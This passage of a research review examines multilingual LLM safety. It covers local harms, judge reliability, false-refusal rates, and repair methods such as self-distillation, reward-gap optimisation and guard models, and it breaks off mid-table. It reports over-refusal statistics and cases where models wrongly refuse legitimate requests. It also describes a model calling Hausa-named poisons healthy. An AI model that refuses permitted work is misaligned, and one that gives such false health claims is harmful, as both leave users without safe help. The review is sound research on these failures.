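Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests and label each one "global" or "local". People almost anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, but recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino request was to explain why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out, and a model without this information may treat the request as an ordinary question about education. Knowledge of local products and laws can also matter, since a product's everyday name may not reveal that it is poisonous, and an act that is legal in one country may be a crime in another.

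About a third of the 7,419 requests involved local harms, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The English share was 42%, so local harms are common in well-resourced languages too. These shares reflect what the writers chose to write and don't measure how often chatbot users encounter local harms.

Aakanksha and colleagues then tested whether training on one kind of harm helps with the other. They trained Aya 23 8B in six of the languages, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, on data that was about 15% safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with starting rates calculated from the reductions they report.

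| Safety examples | Local requests | Global requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global examples alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local requests, which suggests that local harms don't always need their own training data. Training on local examples worked better for both global and local requests, but that advantage may be specific to one training run. It disappeared when the researchers combined local and global examples, and with supervised fine-tuning alone, the results for global, local and combined examples were within two points of each other. In French, harmful answers to local requests increased after training even though the overall rate fell.

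GPT-4 judged all these answers and missed many of the harmful ones. Native speakers who rated a sample found 57% of the starting model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 found 31%. For the trained model, the figures were 31% and 14%. The speakers and GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order, so the finding that training helped is fairly reliable. The comparison between local and global harm is less reliable, because a judge that lacks local knowledge, such as who the Badjao are, will miss the same harms as the model it is judging.

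Local requests reveal different failures, though not necessarily more of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* kept the wording of harmful requests fixed and swapped a generic item, such as an extremist group, for a local one. The open models it tested failed about equally often on both versions. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, poor performance on literal prompts often extended to localised ones. But in *How I Aligned Your Model*, only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that drew an unsafe answer in either version did so in both. A test without local items could therefore get the average failure rate right and still miss many individual failures. A language model wrote that paper's lists of local items, 19 for Swahili and 68 for Indonesian, so the test also leaves out harms outside that model's knowledge.

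### Toxic products in Hausa

Inuwa-Dutse (*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, 2025) asked GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa about the health benefits of two products found in northern Nigeria. *Fiya-fiya* is an insecticide. *Shinkafar bera*, literally "rat's rice", is a rat poison made of aluminium phosphide. The model presented both as good for people. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew that the products were toxic, and the rest had not heard of them.

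Inuwa-Dutse blames too little safety training in Hausa and the model's tendency to favor fluent text over truth. The printed answers point to a simpler cause, that the model had not learned the words. It described two poisons, *fiya-fiya* and *shinkafar bera*, as moringa leaves and a kind of locust, and began to list the locust's nutritional content. It also gave planting dates for *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a cake). The invented answers all sounded equally confident, but only the ones about poisons could kill someone.

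The model should have answered with a warning. More refusals in Hausa would not have prevented this failure, since there is nothing wrong with asking whether a product is healthy. The model may well identify aluminium phosphide as deadly when asked in English, but it cannot use that information here until it connects "rat's rice" with the chemical. A Hausa speaker who supplied that connection would improve both the model's language competence and its safety.

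Another of Inuwa-Dutse's examples is closer to a failure of safety training. When asked for a story using a Hausa proverb that calls someone a hopeless fool, the model wrote one. The proverb's literal words are about a donkey, so a model has to know how people use it to avoid the insult. Elsewhere, the model made up ethnic conflicts caused by bad breath.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Inuwa-Dutse was looking for flaws as part of a competition and asked leading questions. He reports that the failures recurred every time, but not how many times he tried or how many other questions the model answered well. He also ran no matching test in English, so the cases cannot show how much worse the model is in Hausa.

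### Four chatbots in English and Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared more answers. For ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, its researchers put questions about the Iran war to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in March of that year. They asked each question ten times per model in English and in Persian, and collected 800 answers. (The report mentions eight questions, but 800 answers imply ten.)

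ADL found that all four models were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. For example, the researchers asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini called the word antisemitic when answering in English, but its Persian answers mostly discussed strategy and national interests. The English word is rare and immediately recognisable as a slur, while its Persian equivalent is a familiar adjective for bad character. Persian training text will therefore contain far more uses of the word than objections to it. ADL points out that Persian speakers hired to label such text might not object to it either.

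Transfer from English could fix this failure, because the insult is still insulting when translated and the models already recognised it in English. It could not help them recognise insults that look harmless in translation, like the Hausa proverb.

ADL separates these failures of interpretation from gaps in knowledge. Several Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical when it had already begun. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. ADL does not know why. The chatbots may have searched the web less often when the question was in Persian, in which case safety training would make no difference.

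ADL's evidence is qualitative, with no failure rates. ADL has a stake in the subject and judged the answers by what it calls a Western framework. Some of its questions, such as whether Iran spreads antisemitism, depend partly on disputed definitions, and one of the English answers it presents as better cites ADL itself. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only 20 chosen at random and some key examples. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a printed Persian answer from Claude that correctly described the war as under way.

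Repeating a question ten times measures how consistently a model answers it, but ten pointed questions written with a conspiracy-minded user in mind are a poor guide to everyday conversation in Persian. Persian also has far more digital text than Hausa, so any gap in Hausa could be much larger or smaller. The comparison does suggest that a fairly large supply of text did not prevent such failures, even in leading commercial models.

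### Local rules and African experts

For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions by 155 African experts in six countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. From each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that setting. Other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into ten African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues then tested whether 15 guard and general models could tell the two kinds of conversation apart. The table gives F1 scores for five of these models.

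| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The English conversations covered the same African settings, and the best models judged over 98% of them correctly by this measure. The models could apply local norms once somebody had written them down in English. This suggests that most of the loss came from the change of language, not from a lack of cultural grounding, as Abdullahi and colleagues conclude. Eleven of the 15 models also did better when the rules stayed in English, so a developer could have local experts define harm and give the model those rules in English before it can read them in the local language.

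Part of the loss may come from translation. The translated rules averaged a quality score of only 43 out of 100 in Igbo and 66 in Hausa. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped everything scoring below 70, but they had set that threshold with one native speaker in each of four languages, who checked 20 items each. The models tested also only checked conversations and did not answer users.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' answers. Grok 3 wrote country-specific scenarios with safe and harmful requests, and three native speakers labelled every request. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in ten African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Another OpenAI model judged the answers and may have favoured Luna. Even so, Luna, the strongest model, did almost as well in African languages as in English, at least on the kinds of local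 scenario that Grok could generate.

### Wrongful refusals

Safety alignment includes helping with legitimate requests, so wrongly refusing one is also a safety failure. For example, if a model refuses to discuss a medicine with a Zulu-speaking parent, the parent may have to guess the dose. Developers can easily cause more of these refusals while trying to reduce harmful answers.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the widest set of measurements. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with nearly the same wording. They then gave open models safety training in 44 languages and measured false refusals in up to 60.

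| Model | English, before | Other languages, before | English, after | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 33.0% | 23.2% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3% | 2.7% | 10.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Before the training, all four models wrongly refused more often in English than in other languages. Perfect transfer from English would therefore have increased wrongful refusals in those languages. After the training, Olmo's rate of wrongful refusals outside English rose sevenfold, while its English rate hardly changed.

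The true rates are probably lower. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the requests, they judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless ones to be harmless, so some of these refusals may have been right.

Ordinary medical questions draw far fewer refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 of them to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, and these two languages account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. Newer models hardly refused at all, with 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini 3 Flash.

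Other evidence on lower-resource languages is thin and mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues measured false refusals in Hausa, but only in one small model that could barely write the language. Aziz and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests stayed low across 23 languages. *TukaBench* (2026) reports refusal rates often near 50% for safe requests, with no clear difference between English and African languages. The difficulty of the requests probably explains much of the difference between studies, since a request for a recipe is easier to recognise as harmless than a question about poison. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more false refusals in Spanish than in other languages when models were asked to rewrite hateful text politely, but it covers only well-resourced languages.

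Counting refusals also misses people who get no help because the answer is too garbled or incomplete to be of use, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". *TukaBench* likewise found more off-target answers to safe requests in African languages than in English. In Twi, a model can therefore have a low false-refusal rate and still rarely help anyone.

### Mixed languages and scripts

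Many people mix languages when they write, but nearly all these tests are designed as if each person uses only one at a time. Someone who speaks Hausa at home and learned science in English may ask about a medicine in Hausa but use the English words for the drug and the dose. Lemofouet and colleagues describe such mixing as a normal way of communicating in African settings. Other people write one language in the script of another, often because it is easier to type. Aakanksha and colleagues paid people to write requests in Hindi. The writers used Latin letters, and the researchers converted the requests to the Hindi script before running their experiments. This made the data tidier but removed the script the writers had chosen.

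*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on harmful messages and harmless look-alikes, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used with pride by the group it targets. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation technology.

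If a system is no better than chance at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, making it stricter won't help. If it flags 30% of the harmful messages, it also flags about 30% of the harmless ones, and changing the threshold moves both figures together. The developer can only trade silencing users against leaving them unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that a system may look fairest in the language it handles worst, because if it flags almost nothing there, it raises few false alarms.

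These are moderation systems, and a chatbot may handle mixed text better. Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety evaluations leave out such text, so there is little evidence on how often chatbots wrongly refuse it.

### What this means for timing

The same people do much of the work of teaching a model a language and defining harm in it, and sometimes they can do both in one pass. When Lemofouet and colleagues had people correct machine-translated Hausa safety examples, the editors fixed the grammar, restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened, and replaced Western organisations with local ones. This is a good reason to collect language and safety data together.

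The choice of speakers also matters. Before any translation, Lemofouet and colleagues removed four categories of harm that they considered foreign or unimportant in a Hausa setting, including privacy violations and white-collar crime. Other Hausa speakers might well object. A Filipino annotator who isn't Badjao may not notice an insult to the Badjao, just as a Persian speaker may not notice "Jewlike". The people at risk from a harm therefore need a say in defining it. Arranging this takes time and is easier early in a project.

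None of this requires a developer to train language and safety in the same stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* partly tests whether the timing of safety data matters by training both the base version and the finished chat version of Apertus 8B on the same mixture of safety and general instruction data. After DPO, the model built from the base version gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of translated harmful requests, and the one built from the chat version to 1.4%. Outside English, the first had false refusal rates of 7.7% and 5.5% on two sets of requests, compared with 6.3% and 8.0% for the second, so neither starting point was clearly better. Both versions had already been pretrained, so the comparison does not show the effect of adding safety data while a model first learns a language.

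Local harms also keep changing after training ends. The war in ADL's questions began on 28 February 2026, so safety data collected in 2025 could not have covered the rumours that came with it, however early in training developers used the data. Developers can add new terms to a separate filter, such as the regional guard models some groups have built, but someone who speaks the language has to notice the terms first.

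## Whether the gap can be closed afterwards

A developer who finds that a finished model is unsafe in Swahili can train it further, edit its weights or put a filter in front of it. If such repairs are easy and reliable, leaving safety until the model has learned the language does little harm. Researchers published several repair methods in 2025 and 2026. They all start from safe behaviour in English or a few other well-resourced languages, because safe answers written in Swahili are scarce.

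### How self-distillation works

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's output. In self-distillation, the two are copies of the same model, and the teacher does better only because it gets more information. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, from May 2026, applies this to refusals. For a harmful request in Bengali, a training step works as follows:

1. The student receives only the Bengali request.
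2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
3. One of the two writes an answer. In the "on-policy" version it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version the teacher.
4. At each token of that answer, both copies give a probability for every possible next token.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

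Nobody has to write a model answer in any language. The developer needs only the requests and their English versions.

Some tokens matter more than others, since a word like "cannot" decides whether an answer is a refusal. The method therefore gives each token a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

Confidence is 1 when the teacher gives all the probability to one next token and 0 when its 32 most likely candidates have equal probability. Suppose the teacher has a confidence of 0.9 in "cannot" and the student gives that word a probability of 20%. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. For a connecting word where the teacher's confidence is 0.5 and the student's probability is 80%, the weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, so "cannot" counts about seven times as much.

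Training worked better when the teacher saw both the English request and the instruction than when it saw only one. With both, Llama 3 8B failed on 2.0% of test requests after training, compared with 7.0% when the teacher saw only the English request and 8.0% when it saw only the instruction. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead left 11.6% failures and cut the model's score on a multilingual exam from 48.2% to 18.6%.

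### Results in ten languages

The researchers trained four open models on requests from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail's ten languages. The other six languages, including Swahili and Javanese, were not used in training. The researchers compared the method with 11 alternatives. Seven were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and related preference methods, all trained on answers that GPT-4o wrote in the same four languages. The rest included an older form of distillation and a method that strengthens the refusal direction.

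The table gives failure rates before and after on-policy self-distillation. A failure is an answer that is unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant).

| Model | Ten languages | Best alternative | Swahili | Javanese | Multilingual exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% → 2.5% | 11.2% | 32.1% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 1.3% | 32.1% → 32.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% → 2.0% | 6.1% | 69.5% → 4.1% | 39.4% → 5.1% | 48.2% → 48.2% |
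| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% → 5.9% | 12.4% | 99.1% → 33.3% | 15.6% → 3.8% | 58.3% → 58.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% → 10.0% | 12.4% | 94.9% → 67.6% | 19.7% → 16.8% | 64.7% → 66.8% |

Safety improved in languages not included in the training, and exam scores held up. Scores on maths problems stayed level or rose. The alternatives often did worse at preserving scores. Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama 3's exam score to 17.7%, and DPO cut it to 41.5%. However, these tests do not measure false refusals.

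The size of self-distillation's lead over the best alternative depends on which model judges the answers. On a second test of 500 requests per language, with GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen3's failure rate was 6.5% with the better version of self-distillation and 9.1% with the best alternative. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates were 4.2% and 4.6%. Under both judges, both methods brought the failure rate far below its starting level. Human raters confirmed more than 97% of GPT-4o's labels in a sample, but they read English translations of the answers.

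Writing the answers for preference training would have cost about $1,200 in GPT-4o fees. Self-distillation avoids that cost but not the cost of translating requests. For Llama 3, one pass through the training data on a single GPU took 2.1 hours with self-distillation and 1.35 hours with direct preference optimization (DPO). When each method had 30 minutes of training, self-distillation still had a lower failure rate, at 2.7% compared with 11.1% for DPO.

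### Nonsense in Swahili

Qwen3's remaining failure rate in Swahili, 67.6%, is mostly due to failures of language. Invalid answers account for 61.0 percentage points and unsafe answers for 6.7. The 94.9% that Qwen3 scored in Swahili after ordinary DPO also counts invalid answers, so it is not the share of answers that were harmful.

The two problems combine in one printed example, in which a parent asks in Swahili what to charge men for sex with a daughter. The original model, reasoning in English, mistook this for a question about wedding money and then produced a loop of repeated words. The researchers label that reasoning unsafe, but the model had misread the question. After self-distillation, it identified the request as illegal and harmful, but its answer in Swahili was still incoherent.

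Exam-style competence does not predict this problem. Before the training, Qwen3 solved 31.2% of maths questions set in Swahili and Llama 3 solved 30.4%, yet only Qwen3 later failed most of the safety test. A model can evidently understand a language well enough to solve maths questions in it without being able to write a refusal in it.

### Matching the English reward gap

A year earlier, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, had measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language:

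reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. On a geometric average, the model therefore gave the safe answer's tokens nearly five times the probability of the unsafe answer's tokens in English, but only about 5% more in Swahili.

Reward-gap optimisation trains the model until its reward gap in Swahili, multiplied by a constant, matches the original gap in English. A second term in the objective keeps the model's internal states for English requests close to what they were before this training. Zhao and colleagues used 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translated the requests and answers into six languages.

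Llama 3.1's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali. DPO on the same 700 pairs left the Swahili rate at 37.1%. The average exam score in the six languages fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, but the maths score rose. Removing the second term made the model slightly safer on average but worse at following instructions.

Zhao and colleagues blame noisy translations for DPO's poor result. DPO needs good examples in Swahili, whereas their method takes its target from English, where the model is already reliable.

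### Pulling the languages together

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on English preference pairs as usual and add a penalty when a request and its translations produce different internal states. This method needs translations of the requests but not of the answers.

To compute the penalty, they scale each language's state to length 1 and put the states side by side in a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the states line up along each of several perpendicular directions. For two languages whose states have a cosine similarity of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). These are about 1.22 and 0.71 when c is 0.5, and about 1.41 and 0 when the states coincide. Training increases the largest value relative to the others, which pulls all the languages' states towards one direction.

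The lowest-resource languages in this study were Pashto and Kurdish. In Kurdish, Qwen2.5 7B gave safe answers to 12.2% of harmful requests before training, 17.2% after English-only DPO and 97.2% with the penalty added. For Gemma 2 9B, English-only DPO did not help, but adding the penalty raised the rate from 18.9% to 95.0%. The method also worked in Javanese, which was not a training language.

The effect on general ability was mixed. Qwen's average on a multilingual exam fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Bu and colleagues found that applying the penalty in Qwen's middle layers, rather than its last layer, preserved more of its ability but improved safety less.

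Their results for competing methods also show that a low unsafe-response rate can be misleading. After reward-gap optimisation, Qwen gave safe answers to only 4.4% of Swahili requests on one test, but its unsafe-response rate on MultiJail was 0.3%. Both figures can be right if most of the answers were nonsense and were counted as neither safe nor unsafe. A low unsafe-response rate in Javanese is therefore weaker evidence than a high share of safe answers in Kurdish.

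### Finding the layer where meaning dominates

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the safety data. It argues that a model learns to understand many languages, but safety training ties refusals to the wording of only a few. The model's early and late layers group requests by language, but somewhere in the middle a Swahili request lies closer to its English translation than to other Swahili requests. The method uses silhouette scores to find the layer where grouping by meaning most exceeds grouping by language, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

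Yang and colleagues then train a small classifier on that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and train the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. All the safety data were in English, Chinese and Korean. In Swahili, Llama 3.1's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail fell from 46% to 8%, compared with 19% for the best alternatives trained on the same languages. Qwen2.5 7B's rate fell from 56% to 13%, and no alternative reduced it below 44%.

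They also report the most direct evidence on competence. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili exam, steeply at first and then levelling off. A curve of that shape fits the results closely (R² = 0.988), but it has three adjustable constants and all the models come from one family. The classifier can use only what the model has already understood, so a model that is weak in Swahili gives it little information.

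The method works less well when a reader has to infer the harm in a request. When the researchers wrote requests in emoji whose meaning was not obvious, 11% still drew harmful answers, compared with 4% under one of the ordinary preference methods. A local euphemism, such as "rat's rice" for a poison, may cause the same difficulty.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, another recent proposal, starts from the opposite diagnosis, that the model does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough in low-resource languages. If that is the main fault, better language training should also help.

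### Editing a few neurons

The cheapest repair involves no gradual training at all. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, look for "safety neurons", which respond much more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. These neurons overlap less between English and lower-resource languages than among well-resourced languages. The method calculates one change to their incoming weights, ΔW, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

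‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

Here X_harmful and X_harmless hold the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and D is the difference between the neurons' current activity and their activity for the same requests in English. The first term closes that difference, the second keeps activity on harmless requests unchanged, and the third keeps the overall change small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between the terms. The minimum has an exact formula, so it can be found in one calculation. The method needs machine-translated requests of both kinds, but no answers to them.

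The edit produces modest gains. Of 313 harmful requests in Bengali, Qwen2.5 7B answered 98 unsafely before the edit and 60 afterwards. Reward-gap optimisation alone reduced this to 25, and the two methods together reduced it to 11. In Hebrew, a class 3 language on Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, the edit halved Qwen's unsafe answers but raised those of Llama 3.2 3B from 39 to 46. Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because the method used none of the test requests, but it did use other requests in the same languages.

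### How the repairs compare

The table shows what each method changes and one of its results in the lowest-resource languages with reported figures.

| Method | What it changes | Safety data in lower-resource languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Student's token probabilities | Requests in Bengali only | Llama 3 8B, Javanese: failures 39.4% → 5.1% |
| Reward-gap optimisation | Preference for safe over unsafe answers | 100 translated requests with two answers each | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili: failures 37.8% → 10.8% |
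| Consistency training | Internal states of translated requests | Translated requests | Qwen2.5 7B, Kurdish: safe answers 12.2% → 97.2% |
| Semantic alignment (LASA) | Response to a signal from a middle layer | None | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili: unsafe answers 46% → 8% |
| Sparse weight editing | Weights into a few neurons | Translated harmful and harmless requests | Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali: unsafe answers 31.3% → 19.2% |

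These results don't show which method works best. Three of the papers tested the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B on MultiJail in Swahili and reported starting rates of 99.1%, 56.0% and 30.8%. The model and the source of the requests were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team sampled the answers and counted nonsensical ones.

Four of the five studies tested safety in Swahili but in no other sub-Saharan African language, and the fifth, on weight editing, tested none. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Llama 3.1 showed more of the English refusal signal in Swahili than in Twi, Hausa or Amharic, though the choice of harmless text makes that comparison uncertain. A repair that works in Swahili may therefore work less well in Hausa.

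### Local data in Singlish

A developer with access to speakers can also repair a model using local examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lim and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training for Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows words and grammar from Malay and Chinese languages. They included KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, because pairs of better and worse Singlish answers were hard to collect. Supervised fine-tuning combined with KTO reduced toxic output by 99%.

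This result is strong evidence for late training, but the case was favourable. A model that knows English well already understands much of Singlish, so the training mainly had to supply local usage and standards. The same success in Kamba would be much stronger evidence. The study also measured toxicity, which is easier to reduce than compliance with harmful requests.

Data quality can matter more than quantity. The same review describes work on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples matched or outperformed 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, smaller models learned refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points because the training data included ambiguous refusals.

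### Translating before checking

A filter leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind translates a request into English and passes it to an English safety classifier. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that this method outperformed multilingual toxicity classifiers in most low-resource languages. This is likely because English classifiers are trained on far more labelled examples.

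The best models on UbuntuGuard judged conversations from African settings far more accurately in English than in African languages, so translating conversations into English first could help a lot. A perfect translator would recover most of the lost accuracy, but the benchmark's own machine translations into Igbo were poor.

Liang and colleagues object that translation adds computation and can lose the intent that makes a request dangerous, but they measure neither. Translation causes delay because the classifier cannot start until the translator has finished, and a system that also checks answers has to translate those before showing them. The loss of meaning is easier to document. In MultiJail, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming it when translated into Bengali. If a filter's translator made the same mistake when translating from Bengali, the request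 would get through, as would a literal translation of "rat's rice".

Translation can work well in a filter but still produce poor training data. LionGuard 2 (2025), which describes a small moderation model for Singapore, found that adding naively translated examples to the training data made the model worse. A filter translates what a user wrote into the language its classifier handles best. Translated training data instead trains a classifier on Singlish or Malay that nobody writes, so it will miss the insults people really use.

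### Guard models for particular regions

LionGuard 2 was trained on local harm categories and mixed-language text, and it beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. SEALGuard (2025) took a similar approach for South-East Asia, with 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some collected locally and some translated. Its success rate in blocking harmful requests was 48% better than that of Meta's LlamaGuard. CultureGuard (2025) used language models to write culturally adapted examples, which a classifier filtered and native speakers checked. Its guard model, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, did better in languages other than English than models trained on translated English data.

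All these figures come from Lemofouet and colleagues' review, and the tests mostly cover the regions the developers built the models for. On UbuntuGuard, CultureGuard did much worse in African languages than in English, and PolyGuard, another multilingual guard model, did poorly in both. So a guard model for one region cannot replace one built with speakers from another.

A guard model is the easiest safeguard to add late because a developer can build or replace it without changing the chatbot. But it can only block or flag text. If a Hausa speaker asks whether a poison is healthy, a guard that blocks the chatbot's false answer prevents the harm but doesn't warn the speaker. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the guard.

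### Repair compared with joint training

The repairs are strong evidence against Lucas and colleagues' claim that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" in lower-resource languages. Self-distillation removed more than 90% of Llama 3's failures in Swahili without using any Swahili examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* showed that training directly on refusals after pretraining also works in lower-resource European languages.

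The five repair papers are not evidence against joint training. They compare their methods only with other ways of training or changing a finished model, never with a model that received the same safety data while it was learning the language. The nearest comparison is in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where starting from the base or the chat version of Apertus made little difference, but both versions had already finished pretraining. Self-distillation would suit a direct test of joint training because it needs only requests. A developer could run it alongside continued pretraining in Hausa in one copy of a model and afterwards in another, with the same requests and the same amount of computation.

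If repair only means teaching a model to refuse, it apparently doesn't have to wait for competence in the language. Consistency training raised safe answers in Kurdish from 24.4% to 89.4% in a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Llama 2 reached a 3.2% failure rate in Swahili while solving none of the maths problems in that language. Models that can do little else in a language may still refuse in it, perhaps by giving a stock reply or answering in English. This makes them harder to misuse but doesn't help a Swahili speaker. Making them helpful takes language training, which can weaken the refusals again.

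Late repair also seems to take little data or compute, at least for harms that English safety training already covers. A few hundred translated pairs or a few hours on one GPU were enough for large improvements in models of this size. That weakens the argument that safety work takes more resources if it is postponed. The evidence does not extend to local harms, because all of these methods copy judgements from English or other well-resourced languages. Zhao and colleagues defend this in *MPO* by calling safety guidelines universal, which is reasonable for bomb-making instructions but not for judging a Hausa proverb. Speakers of the language still have to supply the local knowledge, and finding them takes longer than the training.

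A later repair also does not help people who use the model before the repair is available. Llama 3 had been public for two years when the self-distillation paper appeared, and a repair does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

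## How developers have ordered language and safety work

What a developer does before release affects how many people use a model before anyone repairs it. In their own documents, developers mostly describe teaching the model its languages first and doing most of its safety training later. Projects for a single lower-resource language differ more in whether they include any safety data in that language.

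### Microsoft's Chichewa and Māori models

The Chichewa and Māori models that Zamir and colleagues published in January 2026 are a clear case of competence first. English is an official language of Malawi, but fewer than 4% of the population speak it, so a good Chichewa model could reach many people who have had little use of chatbots. The team started from the base version of Google's Gemma 3, which had not been through Google's chat and safety training. They then worked in this order:

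1. **Cleaning.** GPT-5 tidied the web text in each language and removed toxic material.
2. **Continued pretraining.** The models trained on about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, in equal parts cleaned web text, machine translations from English, and English.
3. **Instruction tuning.** For Chichewa, the team used about 720,000 examples. Half were in English and nearly all the rest were machine translations, with only 688 native Chichewa examples. Their list of sources includes no dedicated safety collection for either language.
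4. **Merging.** They combined the result with Google's own chat version of Gemma 3.

The table shows average scores on 12 tests in each language, out of 100.

| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Adapted 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Adapted 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa | 37 | 51 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Māori | 37 | 48 | 43 | 52 | 46 |

In both languages, the adapted model with 4 billion parameters beat a Google model almost seven times its size. Microsoft's Azure Translator produced both the synthetic Chichewa training text and the Chichewa versions of most of the tests, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. But the adapted model also improved on tests that professionals had translated. Its reading comprehension score in Chichewa rose from 29%, close to guessing, to 55%.

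Zamir and colleagues based nearly every choice on competence. They picked the starting model by how well it translated, and the data mixture and training method by average test scores. Cleaning the Chichewa text raised the average slightly, from 48.8 to 49.4, so removing toxic material does not seem to have reduced competence. They report no toxicity score for the version trained on uncleaned text, so it is unclear whether the cleaning made the model safer.

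They also chose the merging weights by competence. They had the two weights in the merging formula add up to 1, which makes the base model cancel out:

merged model = (1 − λ) × Google's chat model + λ × language model

With λ at 0, the result is Google's chat model, and a higher λ gives the new language more influence. Chichewa scores peaked at λ = 0.7 and English scores at 0.3. The team chose 0.6 for Chichewa because it gave the best average across the two languages. A developer who also cared about refusals in Chichewa might have chosen a different value, but would have needed a Chichewa safety test to find it.

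### What their safety tests covered

Zamir and colleagues ran three safety tests, all in English. BBQ measures social bias in answers to questions, ToxiGen covers hateful statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how toxic a model's text continuations are. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen, while lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter models.

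| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chat model | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
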